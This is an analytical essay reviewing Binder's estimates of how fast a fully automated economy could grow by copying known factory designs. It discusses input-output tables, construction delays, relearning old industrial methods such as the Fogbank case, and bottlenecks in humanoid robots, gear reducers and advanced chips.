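|---|---|---|
| None | 0.79 | 1.58 |
| 6 months | 0.59 | 0.97 |
| 1 year | 0.49 | 0.75 |
| 2 years | 0.37 | 0.54 |

An economy that copied its factories slowly would gain much less from more productive machines. Doubling the productivity of machines doubles the growth rate if factories can be copied without delay, but raises it by less than half if there is a two-year delay.

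The relevant delay averages about half the construction time, because builders use materials gradually. Binder's six months for buildings therefore corresponds to a factory that takes a year to build. Most factories take one to two years today, although *The AI Industrial Explosion* mentions that Tesla built its Shanghai car plant in 168 days. Even with an average delay of two years for buildings and three months for equipment, the model gives a growth rate of 0.47 before mining costs, so slow construction alone would not bring growth anywhere near today's rates.

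Binder later gave every industry its own delay, with extra time for plants that are hard to start up, such as chip factories. This gave a rate of 0.68, close to the 0.63 from a simpler version with similar delays. But he assumed that permits took no time and that builders matched the fastest demonstrated times. He also left out the queues for equipment such as turbines and transformers, on the grounds that a backlog of orders is not building time. That is fair once every supplier has expanded, but in the first few years buyers will still have to wait for transformers.

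### How far the result depends on the data

American industry might be unusually good at copying itself, so Binder repeated the calculation for 18 members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. He used coarser tables with 45 industries and assumed free labour. The rate was 0.39 in Germany, 0.50 in Japan, 0.54 in the United States and 0.68 in France. The average was the same as the American rate, which gives a doubling time of 1.3 years. He left the United Kingdom and Ireland out of the average because problems in the data made their rates much higher. In Ireland, for example, multinational companies book profits that they earn elsewhere.

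This makes it unlikely that the result is specific to the United States. It is weaker evidence that the method is right, because any flaw would affect the results for all these countries alike. They are also rich economies with similar factories. Binder could not find detailed enough tables for developing countries, though he suspects they would show faster growth because their industries use more labour and less machinery. The international comparison is in an appendix he wrote with heavy AI assistance, and he describes the appendices as less polished than the rest.

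Binder also tried a tenfold increase in the cost of robots and computing. At emergency utilization, the growth rate fell from 0.79 to 0.46 and the doubling time rose from 0.9 to 1.5 years. At current utilization, the economy took 2.1 years to double. Binder writes that a tenfold increase would not affect growth significantly. That seems too strong for a fall of more than 40%, though growth would remain far above anything in the historical record.

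Tenfold may not be the worst case either. Binder relies on the researcher Joe Carlsmith's estimate of the computing power needed to match a human brain, and its plausible range spans a factor of ten thousand. If the first adequate AI workers needed a hundred times as much computing power as Binder assumes, computers would no longer be a minor expense. Binder expects the cost to fall quickly, but that would require technological progress, which his calculation is meant to exclude.

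### What dollar tables can miss

The tables are in dollars, while growth depends on physical quantities such as tonnes of steel and hours of machine time. The calculated growth rate stays the same if a price changes equally for every buyer. If the price of steel doubled, for example, all the dollar amounts for steel would change, but each machine would still contain the same amount of steel. Errors arise when buyers pay different prices for the same thing, or when one industry sells very different things.

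Binder's 398 industries are still broad. *The AI Industrial Explosion* notes that the 2017 tables put precious-metal mines in the same category as iron mines. A shortage of silver would therefore be hard to see. So would a shortage of the specialised machines that make advanced chips, because they are counted within a much larger machinery industry.

The official statistics give the amount of capital for only about 70 groups of industries, not for each of the 398 industries, so Binder assigned every industry in a group the same capital per dollar of output. This is probably a more serious weakness than the lack of detail about materials, because his growth rate depends mainly on how much capital each industry needs.

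He found that coarse tables tend to make growth look slower. The estimated growth rate for the United States is 0.54 a year with 45 industries and 0.61 with 398, because broad categories mix industries that need little capital with others that need a lot. Finer tables might therefore raise the estimate, but they would not necessarily reveal a scarce part. The tables describe a year in which suppliers could meet demand at the prevailing price, and they don't show how much more those suppliers could have made.

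The official statistics also value equipment after subtracting depreciation. A ten-year-old press may count for half the price of a new one while stamping nearly as many parts. An economy that had to build all its presses new would pay the full price, so Binder's growth rate may be too high. However, most machines in a fast-growing economy would be young and would not need replacing for years, which would partly offset this.

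### A maximum rate and a likely one

The maximum growth rate that Binder calculated from the recipes assumes that every industry expands in the right proportion and that nobody builds the wrong factory. Real investors make mistakes and quarrel over land, so the actual rate could be much lower even if all of his data were perfect.

Full automation also matters more than the small cost of robots might suggest. The economists Jones and Tonetti estimated that if machines had kept improving since 1950 but had never taken over any new tasks, American business would have lost about 87% of its productivity growth up to 2023. Better machines add little when other necessary tasks still limit production. Binder's result assumes full automation, so this estimate doesn't contradict it, but it is a reason not to expect partial automation to produce some fraction of his growth rate.

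A commenter in the online discussion *Does a need for broad automation really place a speed limit* argues that with today's technology it would be far too expensive to multiply the world's physical capital tenfold in ten years. That would take growth of about 26% a year, while China's electricity production grew by about 14% a year from 2004 to 2007. The commenter is probably right about an economy that needs people in its factories.

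Binder disagrees with the sceptics mostly about what happens once machines can replace the workers. His calculation supports the central claim of the argument for copying, which is that industry could then double every year or two without further invention, provided its production methods remained usable.

The input-output equation assumes that condition, as the simpler algebra did. There is some evidence that fixed recipes can give good forecasts. In 1945 Leontief used his tables to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and came within a couple of percentage points. But five years of ordinary growth is a much easier test than several doublings.

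The recipes could become considerably worse and growth would still exceed familiar rates. In a one-machine economy that grows at 0.59 a year and loses a tenth of its stock to wear each year, each dollar's worth of machines must make 69 cents' worth of new ones a year. To grow at 0.10 a year, roughly as the East Asian economies did, it would need to make only 20 cents' worth. To slow growth to that rate, the equipment needed per unit of output would have to rise to about three and a half times its current level across all of industry, or much higher if the increase affected only mines and wells. More equipment of the same kind would not relieve a shortage of an input that no existing recipe can supply in sufficient quantity.

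## Rearranging industry without inventing anything new

An economy has options between building more of today's factories and inventing better ones. It can change what it makes, producing fewer sofas and more lathes. It can also use methods that engineers have known for decades but that firms gave up because they needed too many workers. Binder examines both options in later parts of *The AI Industrial Explosion*.

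### Changing what industry makes

The American economy has the wrong proportions for copying itself. *The AI Industrial Explosion* compares each industry's present share of output with its share in an economy growing at the maximum rate:

| Industry | Share today | Share at maximum growth |
|---|---|---|
| Construction | 4.7% | 19.5% |
| Machinery | 1.1% | 17.1% |
| Primary metals | 0.6% | 6.7% |
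| Fabricated metals | 1.0% | 6.4% |
| Electronics | 1.1% | 6.4% |
| Motor vehicles | 1.8% | 6.2% |

These shares are measured by value at today's prices, which would change, so the exact percentages mean little. But machinery would clearly have to become many times more important, and that would take time even if every machine were a familiar type.

Binder first estimates the time with a simple model. Investors divert a share *i* of the existing economy's yearly output *Y* to a fully automated sector, which reinvests everything it makes and can grow at a rate *g* by itself. Its stock of equipment *K* then changes by

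d*K*/d*t* = *gK* + *iY*

If it takes *v* dollars' worth of equipment to produce a dollar of output a year, the automated sector becomes as large as the old economy after

*t* = (1/*g*) × ln(1 + *gv*/*i*)

About 13% of American output goes into buildings and equipment. If all of this went to the automated sector, total output would double in about five years. If investors diverted only 0.1%, it would take about twelve. The difference is this small because the doubling time depends on the logarithm of the share invested, and a sector that doubles roughly every year quickly makes up for a small start.

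This model treats all equipment as interchangeable, so Binder also built one with 71 industries. It keeps the production methods of 2017 and holds consumption and net exports at today's level, so the expansion doesn't require people to consume less. An imaginary planner decides at each moment how much of each industry's capacity to use, up to all of it, and where to install new equipment.

Over a long enough period, the best plan is to move towards the fastest-growing mix of industries and switch to the desired product near the end, much as a driver makes a detour to reach a motorway. This result, called the turnpike theorem, holds almost regardless of which product the planner wants.

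In the model, machinery and primary metals double within months, because they start so small that the planner can easily redirect resources to them. Utilities, mainly electricity, grow slowest because they are already a large part of the economy and power stations need a great deal of equipment for each dollar of output. The machinery industry must multiply its own capacity before it can supply a second set of power stations. Binder measures the size of the economy by the output of utilities, since every industry needs energy.

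The table gives his results for plants running at emergency utilization, with and without delays in putting new equipment to work.

| Share of output reinvested | Average delay | First doubling of energy | Second doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything above today's consumption | None | 2.4 years | 1.4 years |
| Everything above today's consumption | 6 months | 4.1 years | 1.9 years |
| At most 50% | 6 months | 4.3 years | 2.3 years |
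| At most 30% | 6 months | 5.3 years | 3.2 years |

Even under the most favourable assumptions, energy output does not double within two years. With realistic delays, doubling takes about four years. The second doubling takes about half as long as the first because the economy already has most of the machine builders and metalworks it needs, and it can grow at close to the maximum rate.

Raising the reinvestment rate above about 70% would not help much, because the industries that make equipment cannot expand any faster, however much money investors offer them. Tearing down shops and houses for their materials would save a few months at best. Binder expects prices of physical goods to rise at first, as investors outbid everyone else for machinery and building workers, and he thinks factories might employ more people during the boom.

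The transition would take longer in practice, because real investors would not coordinate as well as the planner and robots would still be learning to build. But Binder notes that an economy approaching full automation would probably have expanded its machinery industry already. He also starts from the American economy, with trade frozen. The United States imports much of its machinery, so the world as a whole probably has a better mix than these figures suggest.

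None of this requires new designs, because changing the mix only means copying some things sooner than others. The objection from scale could still apply to the extra mines and power stations.

### Methods for an economy without human workers

Binder also estimates how much faster industry could grow if firms chose their methods again to suit cheap robot labour and high interest rates.

The simplest change is to stop providing things that only human workers need. A mining company, for example, buys lunches, rents offices, runs a payroll department and uses trucks with cabs. Binder removed such items from the list of inputs and equipment. He cut the cost of vehicles and factory buildings by 10%, since they would still be needed but could do without cabs or locker rooms. Offices and shops account for most of the savings. This change alone raises the maximum growth rate from 0.68 to 0.88 a year,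 and Binder is more confident in it than in the others. His treatment of legal and accounting services is cruder, since he had to guess how much of that work concerns employees.

Firms could also run the average plant more like the best ones. In a typical American manufacturing industry, a plant at the 90th percentile makes roughly 50% more from the same inputs than the average plant. Based on research by Bloom and colleagues, Binder estimates that good management could close only about a third of this gap. The rest comes from factors such as location, pricing and data errors. He assumes half of the improvement would save labour, which robots would already have made cheap, so the effect on growth is modest.

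Equipment could be cheaper and wear out sooner. If the economy doubled every year, it would grow about a billionfold during the life of a machine built to last thirty years, and the machine would be a negligible part of industry for nearly all that time. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a durable machine costs $100 and loses a thirtieth of its value each year, while a flimsy one does the same job, costs $60 and loses a sixth. The yearly cost of each is its price multiplied by the sum of the interest rate and the rate of wear:

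| Interest rate | Durable machine | Flimsy machine |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $8.30 | $13.00 |
| 60% | $63.30 | $46.00 |

The durable machine is the better buy at today's interest rates, but the flimsy one is better at 60%, roughly the return investors could earn in an economy that doubled every fourteen months.

It is unclear how far engineers could go in this direction, since a power line must still carry its current and a foundation must still support its load. Binder thinks a 10% cut in equipment requirements is probably conservative. For larger cuts, he relied on limits that the AI model Claude suggested for each kind of equipment, and he acknowledges that no measurements support them. It is also doubtful whether such equipment counts as a known design. A factory hall that lasts five years needs no scientific discovery, but if nobody has yet built one cheaply enough, someone will have to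 develop it.

Finally, firms could use more labour and less machinery. Binder estimates that robots and computers could replace a worker for about 8% of the present wage. How far firms would respond depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how much they shift between inputs when relative prices change. If it is zero, they keep the same ratio of labour to machinery. If it is 0.5, a tenfold fall in the price of labour relative to machinery leads them to use about three times as much labour per machine (10^0.5 ≈ 3.2). In Binder's central case, half of the industries cut the machinery they need per unit of output by more than half. But economists have estimated this elasticity from small changes in wages, and Binder applies it to a much larger fall. He warns readers not to take the numbers too seriously.

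### Recipes from 1947

History shows more concretely what industry looks like with more workers and fewer machines. Binder applied his method to American input-output tables going back to 1947. If labour were free, as in a fully automated economy, the maximum growth rate would be more than twice as high with the methods of 1947 as with those of 2017.

Growth in Binder's model depends on how much equipment each industry ties up, and firms spent those decades replacing workers with equipment, so this result doesn't mean that technology has gone backwards. BEA (2026), the statistical agency that publishes the input-output tables, reports that additional capital has been the largest source of American growth over the long term. Binder gives the example of a steel mill that employed fifty workers in 1947 and another that employed five in 2017 but needed far more machinery. The modern mill is cheaper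 when wages are high, but the old one can be cheaper when robots cost almost nothing.

An economy using only 1947 methods could not build modern robots or computers, so Binder imagines five islands, each with the complete methods of one year: 1947, 1963, 1972, 1987 and 2017. Only the 2017 island makes robots and computers, and it ships them to the others. The islands also trade goods that have changed little, such as aluminium and electricity. Each must produce everything else for itself, so a smelter on the 1972 island relies on construction and law firms that use 1972 methods.

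A linear program, a standard method for finding the best combination within fixed limits, then chooses the source of each traded good. It checks whether any combination of recipes could supply all the materials and equipment that a given growth rate requires. If one can, it tries a higher rate, until it finds the highest that works. The recipes in the solution come mostly from four of the five years, with few from 1972. Heavy industrial materials tend to come from the oldest tables, and machinery tends to come from the 1987 table.

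Only 97 of the 398 industries make products that Binder could compare across at least some of the years. For the most reliable group he compared physical quantities, such as tonnes or kilowatt-hours. For the least reliable he had to use sales adjusted for inflation, mostly between 1987 and 2017. His main results, with short construction delays, are:

| Methods allowed | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
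|---|---|---|
| 2017 methods | 0.68 | 12 months |
| 2017 methods without offices and other human needs | 0.88 | 9 months |
| The same, with better management, cheaper equipment and more labour | 1.28 to 1.41 | 6 to 7 months |
| Older methods for the most comparable goods, without human needs | 1.12 | 7 months |
| Older methods for all comparable goods, with better management and cheaper equipment | 1.69 to 1.84 | about 5 months |

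Binder's overall estimate is a growth rate of 1 to 2 a year, or a doubling time of four to eight months. It assumes that the economy reinvests everything, and he did not recalculate how poorer ores and costlier energy would affect the new mix of methods. The 1.12 figure is better founded than the upper end, which depends on the parts he trusts least: the less comparable goods, the gains from management and the redesign of equipment.

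Even that figure has weaknesses. A tonne of metal from 1947 counts the same as a tonne from 2017, although the modern tonne may be purer or stronger. Old plants also used less equipment partly because they had few pollution controls, which people may still want. Binder had no complete record of what capital consisted of in 1947, so he used the proportions of 1963. The official value of capital in 1947 may also be misleadingly low, because private firms had invested little during the Depression and the war, and old equipment counts for less than new equipment that does the same work.

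There is also evidence that machines themselves have improved. In *Past Automation and Future A.I*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) estimate that for any given task, capital's productivity has grown at least three percentage points a year faster than labour's, a relative gain of about eightfold over seventy years. This doesn't contradict Binder's finding, since industry can use more capital even as each machine improves, if firms keep giving machines more of the work. But it suggests that the best method would often combine a 1947 division of labour with modern machines. Binder's islands rule out this combination within an industry, so they may understate what firms could do with existing technology. It would be a fairly modest change to known methods, though nobody has tried it at scale.

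### Whether an abandoned method is still known

A process that worked at industrial scale in 1947 counts as a known design, but the people who ran it have died, and most of the firms that supplied its tools have closed or switched to other products. Binder's growth rates for old methods apply to an economy that has already recovered the skills and rebuilt the supply of tools. His calculation of the transition, in which the first doubling takes four years, uses only the methods of 2017. He has not estimated how long it would take to get the old methods working again.

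Written instructions may not be enough, because much of what skilled workers know is tacit, meaning they can use it but would struggle to put it into words. In *How Technology Grows (a restatement of definite optimism)*, Wang compares this with cooking. Someone who has never cooked before will probably make a poor meal, even with a good kitchen and a very detailed recipe.

The United States had to relearn one such process to make a secret material, code-named Fogbank, for the W76, a nuclear warhead carried by submarine missiles. According to The War Zone's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes*, the plant that made Fogbank closed after the last W76 was finished in 1989. In 2000, the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the country's warheads, decided to make more Fogbank. It had kept few records, as Washington Examiner's *The Fog of War* recounts, and almost everyone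 who knew the process had retired or left.

The agency built a new plant and reconstructed the process from its records. The new material was purer than the old, but the warhead needed an impurity that the original process had left in, so engineers had to change the process to put it back. The War Zone reports that the agency certified the process only in 2008, eight years after the decision to restart. In *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), GAO, the US Congress's auditor, put the cost overrun at $69 million and the delay to the refurbished warheads at a year or more.

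Sources disagree about how much of this was due to lost knowledge. In answers published by the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, the agency denied that it had forgotten how to make Fogbank, though it conceded that retirements had made the work harder. The Center has also argued that the case shows bad management rather than a lack of expertise. GAO provides good evidence for this. The agency had recognised beforehand that it lacked the knowledge and facilities, and had planned to practise in a pilot plant, but it didn't use the plant as intended. The new factory opened about a year late, partly because of disagreements over safety rules. Bad management can explain the missed deadline, but not why a process that followed the old records made the wrong material.

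Better records might have helped, but they don't guarantee success either. The Rocky Flats Plant in Colorado made the plutonium cores of most American warheads until 1989. *Raiders of the Lost Archive* (Coggeshall 2020) describes hundreds of boxes of the plant's notebooks, drawings and welding procedures in a Denver vault. Yet GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2008) says the government lost the ability to make the cores when the plant closed. Los Alamos was told to restore that ability in 1996, and twelve years later GAO was still asking for a proper budget and schedule.

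Warhead parts are an extreme case because they are secret, they have to meet exact specifications, and one customer buys them in small numbers. Textbooks and patents describe how to make steel and aluminium, many producers make them, and a slightly impure batch usually still has a buyer. Poorer countries also still use some labour-intensive methods, which engineers could study in operation.

An automated economy would also have far more engineers. AI systems could read every surviving notebook and patent and run hundreds of trials at once where the weapons agency ran a few. This would especially help with a problem like Fogbank's, where nobody knew which detail of the old process mattered. The economy would need to relearn each method only once, because plants could share the software. But more engineers would not make a furnace heat up faster or a durability test finish sooner, and factories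 that had never made the old-style machines would have to build the first ones.

If an old process is hard to recover, inventing a replacement may be quicker than relearning it. According to GAO, the weapons agency eventually developed a substitute for Fogbank that was cheaper and easier to make, but should have done so sooner.

The economy could grow at 0.88 a year with current methods while engineers relearned the old ones. If relearning took two years and then allowed growth of 1.12 a year, the economy would end up about 40% smaller than if the old methods had been available from the start, a loss it could recover in about five months of further growth.

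## Whether robots and their chips are finished designs

All these growth rates depend on the assumption that someone has already invented the robot worker and that industry then copies it by the million. The robot's design when copying starts therefore matters a great deal, because a factory equipped to build a robot with fragile hands would build large numbers of robots with that flaw.

In the 1970s, the innovation researchers James Utterback and William Abernathy described how new products mature. At first, firms sell competing versions and make them with general-purpose tools, because they expect to change the product soon. Eventually, most firms settle on one layout, which Utterback and Abernathy called the dominant design. Firms can then afford specialised machinery and put more of their inventive effort into the production process.

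A machine is safe to copy in huge numbers only if its layout is settled, builders know how long it lasts in hard use, and suppliers already make its parts in volume.

### Five kinds of robot

*How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a study for Epoch AI, estimated how many robots the world made in 2025 and how fast output had grown since 2022.

| Type | Output in 2025 | Doubling time |
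|---|---|---|
| Wheeled robots | 33 million | 3.5 years |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years |
| Industrial arms | 570,000 | 8 years |
| Quadrupeds (four-legged robots) | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |

Industrial robot arms are mature. Factories have used them for about sixty years, so their owners know how they wear, and several large firms compete to supply them. Production grows slowly because the existing market is well supplied. When Chinese manufacturing expanded in the 2010s, sales began to grow quickly again after a long plateau.

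Drones and wheeled robots are mature too, but only for a narrow range of jobs. Most of the wheeled robots are vacuum cleaners, so their maturity is weak evidence about a machine that could maintain a steelworks. Quadrupeds are at an intermediate stage. They are used steadily in inspection and security, but most of this work is walking around and looking at things. Chinese makers sell simple ones for about $1,600.

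Humanoids have the fastest growth and the least settled design. Denain and Rivière warn against extrapolating their growth, because it started from a tiny base and most buyers wanted the robots for research or marketing. The growth has continued so far. According to GDN Online, the research firm Smart Analytics Global counted about 19,100 humanoids shipped in the first half of 2026, up from 5,100 a year earlier. Shipments therefore again doubled roughly every six months.

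### Ten million humanoids a year

Denain and Rivière worked out what manufacturers would need to make ten million humanoid robots a year, about 600 times the output of 2025. They assumed that AI could control a humanoid well enough for most manual work, that customers wanted that many, and that human engineers and workers would do the building without help from the robots.

New factories would take six to nine months to build in China if money were no constraint, and two years or more in most Western countries. Tesla's Shanghai plant went from groundbreaking to trial production in eight months. Binder gives 168 days for the same plant, but that presumably covers only construction, not setting up the production line. Western firms could save time by converting car plants, which takes six to ten months.

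Making ten million humanoids a year would require about 110 million square feet of factory space, roughly twenty plants the size of Tesla's in Texas. Denain and Rivière base this estimate on the production target of a single factory, Agility Robotics' RoboFab. They cut the target of 10,000 robots a year by 40% to be cautious, but RoboFab currently makes only 150 to 500. The estimate is still believable, because car factories achieve a similar output per square foot. Building the plants would take about 40,000 people and running them would take 40,000 to 120,000, a small workforce for a major industry.

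Most humanoid components are plentiful. For instance, the world makes about 7 billion cameras a year, and even a million humanoids would use less than 0.1% of that. The scarcest components are precision reducers, the gearboxes that convert a motor's fast, weak rotation into the slow, strong movement of a joint. A humanoid needs 20 to 40 of them. The table uses Denain and Rivière's figures for a fairly simple humanoid without very dexterous hands.

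| Type of reducer | World output per year | Needed per humanoid | Humanoids this could supply | Needed for ten million humanoids |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planetary (e.g. thighs) | 3 million | 6 | 500,000 | 60 million |
| Cycloidal (e.g. elbows) | 2 million | 4 | 500,000 | 40 million |
| Strain wave (e.g. wrists) | 12 million | 12 | 1 million | 120 million |

Current output of reducers is enough for only about 500,000 humanoids a year, even if none went to other machines. Making ten million humanoids a year would require twenty times the current output of planetary and cycloidal reducers and ten times the current output of strain wave reducers.

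Overcoming this shortage would not require a new gearbox design. Reducers need demanding tolerances of micrometres, but not the clean rooms that chips require. Denain and Rivière expect reducer output to at least double by 2028 and quadruple by 2030. They think a huge surge in demand could raise it ten- to thirtyfold.

A twentyfold increase in three years, which would mean multiplying output by 2.7 each year, has precedents. In the Second World War, the United States multiplied its production of fighter planes by 2.8 a year and of synthetic rubber by almost 5. But governments have also fallen well short of that pace even when they badly wanted the product. After Russia invaded Ukraine, American and European production of artillery shells grew only 1.7-fold a year.

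If the surge began at the end of 2027, Denain and Rivière think makers could clearly reach an annual rate of 1.5 to 3 million humanoids by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million. They think more than 15 million is unlikely without unusual luck, and probably without highly dexterous hands.

Better hands would make the shortage worse. Denain and Rivière estimate that Tesla's current humanoid, Optimus, has roughly 50 actuators (motor-driven joints) per hand. If most makers chose such complex hands, each robot might need at least three times as many reducers. Many would be tiny reducers for the fingers, and existing suppliers may not be equipped to make those in quantity.

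### The argument over hands

Binder argues that hardware is not what limits robots. Industrial arms have been stronger and more precise than human arms for over fifty years, but they could not see or think, so engineers had to program every motion in advance. Machines controlled by people have handled radioactive material since the late 1940s, and have also built structures under water and performed surgery. If a person can do a job by controlling a machine, the machine's hardware is good enough for that job, and a sufficiently capable AI could control it instead.

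He doesn't think robots need excellent hands either. Amputees farm and weld with split hooks, which are two rigid fingers worked by a cable. The rest of a robot is motors, metal, batteries and electronics, much like a car, so he expects mass-produced robots to cost tens of thousands of dollars each. Unitree, a Chinese manufacturer, already sells a child-sized humanoid for about $13,500.

The remote-control argument is good because it separates the quality of the body from the quality of the mind. But people used these machines mostly where they could not go themselves, so the machines didn't have to match the speed or cost of a human hand. The split hook also gives its wearer some feeling, through the pull of the cable on the shoulder.

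The roboticist Rodney Brooks, in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, takes the opposite view of humanoids. He calls it "pure fantasy thinking" to expect that within decades they will be able to do any manual job as well as a person. Brooks has long experience in robotics, and his company Rethink Robotics sold thousands of robots to factories. He also has a stake in the outcome, because his present company makes wheeled warehouse robots, and investors have asked him why anyone would need them when humanoids are coming.

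The most common robot hand is still the parallel-jaw gripper, developed in the 1960s, which has two fingers that open and close. According to Brooks, nobody has made jointed fingers that are strong and durable enough for industrial use. Robots also lack a sense of touch. A human hand has about 17,000 receptors for light touch alone, according to a Fortune (2025) article on Brooks's essay.

Brooks thinks the leading companies are training their robots on the wrong data. Tesla and the American start-up Figure rely on videos of people working, which show how hands move but not how hard they press. He contrasts this with speech recognition, where engineers processed the sound to bring out the features people need to understand speech before letting a computer learn from it. Images of hands leave out much of what a person uses to do the job. His colleague Benjie Holson estimates from videos that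 current robots work to within one to three centimetres, which is precise enough to fold a towel but far too imprecise to fit a small screw.

Much of this argument is about learning, and full automation assumes that AI has somehow learned to do the work. That assumption removes the worry about training data, but not the one about mechanical wear. A weak finger joint will break whatever software controls it, though better software might strain it less or make do with a simpler hand. Denain and Rivière cite Physical Intelligence, a robotics company whose software has done high-precision tasks with simple grippers.

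### What humanoids were doing in late 2026

Tesla is now trying to mass-produce a humanoid with complex hands. *Tesla ramps Optimus to hundreds a week, but the robots can't generalize* (Lambert, 2026) summarises a report by the news site The Information. Output rose from a few dozen robots a week in the second quarter of 2026 to several hundred a week in August. Tesla kept most of them for testing, training and collecting data. The ones in its factories did specific programmed tasks in supervised areas. Tesla doesn't intend to sell this version, because the commercial one must meet stricter durability standards.

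The hands are a large part of the problem. Tesla has struggled for over a year to make Optimus's hands durable and to assemble them reliably, according to *Tesla Reportedly Can't Get the Hands to Work on Its Optimus Robot* (Tangermann, 2026). The company is now developing a replaceable "sensing glove" instead of building touch sensors into the hand itself.

Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, acknowledged some of this on a call with investors in October. According to *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem* (Lambert, 2026), he said the company still had to make sure the robot didn't wear out after a month. One of his engineers added that custom gears were a reliability concern. Musk expects to deliver robots to outside customers around the end of 2027, though he has missed such targets before. In January 2025 he said Tesla would build about 10,000 that year,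 but Fortune (2026) cites an estimate by the research firm Omdia that Tesla and Figure each shipped a few hundred at most.

Tesla has installed most of a production line designed for a million robots a year. *Tesla begins humanoid production in California* (Owens, 2026) quotes Musk as saying it would take "a year, maybe longer" to reach that rate while the company works through different designs. Tesla has therefore bought specialised machinery before settling on a product. Utterback and Abernathy's account suggests this is risky, because each change to the hand may force Tesla to change the line as well.

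Chinese companies have made far more humanoids. Unitree had built about 18,000 by August 2026, according to Gasgoo's *Unitree Robotics rolls out around 18,000 humanoid robots to date* (2026). Its rival AgiBot had reached 20,000 by September, according to Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026). So companies can already copy humanoids by the thousand, though it is less clear how much work these robots do.

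Counterpoint Research found that over 60% of the humanoids shipped in the first half of 2026 went to entertainment, performances, research and the production of training data. TechNode's *Chinese Makers Accounted for More Than 97% of Global Humanoid Robot Shipments* (2026) reports that industrial and commercial uses made up over 70%, which seems to contradict this. The figures could both be right if "commercial" includes entertainment, such as robots dancing in a shopping centre. Neither figure measures how much the robots produce or how many hours they run between failures.

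A robot may not need to last very long, however. In Binder's model, a $30,000 body replaces four people, who would cost $280,000 a year between them. The yearly cost of replacing worn-out bodies would then depend on their service life as follows:

| Service life | Cost of bodies per year | Share of the labour cost saved |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | $360,000 | 129% |
| 6 months | $60,000 | 21% |
| 1 year | $30,000 | 11% |
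| 5 years | $6,000 | 2% |

These figures leave out repairs, electricity and computing. A robot that wore out after a month would cost more than the workers it replaced, but one that lasted a year would be a bargain, even though most factory owners today would consider it shoddy. If the hands were the only parts that wore out quickly, owners could replace just the hands.

Rapid growth would also make early mistakes matter less. In a fleet that doubled every year, three-quarters of the robots would be less than two years old, so an improved hand would soon be on most of them. But builders would have little time to find out how long a new design lasts, because the fleet would grow to 32 times its size during a five-year endurance test.

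### Doing without the humanoid

The case for humanoids is that they could do existing jobs without changes to the workplace. Brooks quotes the head of Figure, who contrasts one humanoid that does millions of tasks with millions of different robots that each do one. Designing one robot instead of millions is attractive if engineers are scarce and expensive, but they would be neither in a fully automated economy.

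Binder expects most robot workers to look nothing like people. They would include arms on factory floors, self-driving excavators and manipulators on wheeled bases. A delivery company would do better to buy a self-driving van than a humanoid driver. Factories require dexterous hands today partly because their designers had human workers in mind. A robot arm could have a drill or welding torch fixed to its end, so it wouldn't need fingers to hold the tool.

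Warehouses have already adapted some of their work to suit simple robot hands, so nobody had to build better ones for it. Suction cups have become common for handling parcels. Brooks describes how packaging has evolved along with them, so that suction cups now pick up soft parcels for home delivery faster and more easily than any other method.

Such changes would use known components, although somebody would still have to design each new workstation and test it. This is ordinary engineering that many AI engineers could do in parallel. It also avoids some of the scarcest parts. Reducers would still matter, because industrial arms use them too, but a machine fixed to the floor needs none for hips, knees or ankles. (Nearly all of these machines would still need motors, many of which contain rare-earth magnets.)

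Repairs and installation, such as reaching a leaking pipe behind a boiler or rewiring an old control cabinet, are probably the hardest jobs to redesign, because the work differs each time and much of the equipment will stay in use for years. But new plants could have parts that simple grippers can swap, and people could do some of the remaining repairs in the meantime. So an industrial explosion doesn't seem to need a finished humanoid design, though it would probably start more slowly without one.

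### Chips as a bottleneck

Robots also need computers to control them. Unlike humanoids, the most advanced chips have a design that already works extremely well, but almost nobody can make them. Manufacturers print the finest circuit patterns with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, which uses light of a very short wavelength. Only the Dutch company ASML sells the machines for this. It depends on specialist suppliers of mirrors and lasers, and customers may wait a year or more for a machine.

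Commenters discussed this problem with Binder under the first part of his series. One had long thought that advanced chips would probably be the main obstacle to doubling the world's physical capital, and that doubling chip production every year with current technology could be difficult. He still expected a fairly fast industrial explosion, but wanted someone to analyse the bottleneck properly.

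Binder replied that chips are too small a part of the capital stock to hold back an economy already set up for growth. Such an economy could make up for long lead times by expanding chip production further in advance. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that chips and the tools to make them are 2% of all capital and arrive two years late, in an economy that would otherwise grow at 0.59 a year. The economy would roughly triple during the wait, so it would have to commit about three times as much to chip equipment as it otherwise would. This would raise the total capital it needs by about 4% and lower its growth rate only to 0.57.

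The commenter still doubted that spending more would be enough to expand such a complex industry so far, even if the bottleneck appeared only after the fourth doubling. This objection is reasonable because the calculation assumes that chip makers can always expand if they order early enough. Four doublings would require sixteen times as many chips, and if a single mirror maker could not keep up, spending on everything else would not help. Binder admitted that he had not studied the question in detail and that his broad industry categories could hide such a shortage.

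ASML would be copying its own machine, which should be easier than copying a rival's, but it has never had to expand nearly this fast.

The size of the problem depends on how much computing a robot needs. Binder's central assumption implies that a server with eight AI processors can control about thirty robots around the clock. Ten million robots would then need about 2.7 million processors, fewer than chip makers already produce in a year. If each robot needed a thousand times as much computing, ten million would need 2.7 billion processors. Binder agreed that this could slow growth considerably for a while.

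Bara (2025), in *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*, argues that physical tasks need far more computing than office work, and estimates that tasks such as skilled handling need 10^15 to 10^18 operations per second. The bottom of this range matches Binder's assumption, and the top is a thousand times higher. Bara describes his model's parameters as rough estimates. Tesla plans to fit Optimus with its own AI5 chip, so its engineers evidently expect the robot to need far less computing than the top of the range, but Optimus cannot yet do general work.

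Another commenter suggested that it might be hard to make many more EUV machines, but much easier to make more of the older kinds of chip. This is a strong reply, because older chips can also run AI. TSMC made Nvidia's A100, a leading AI processor of 2020, without EUV. The A100 does about a third as many calculations per second as the H100, the processor in Binder's servers, and uses a little under twice as much electricity per calculation. An economy that relied on A100s would therefore need about three times as many processors. That is well within the tenfold increase in robot and computing costs that Binder tested, and growth in that test was still 0.46 a year.

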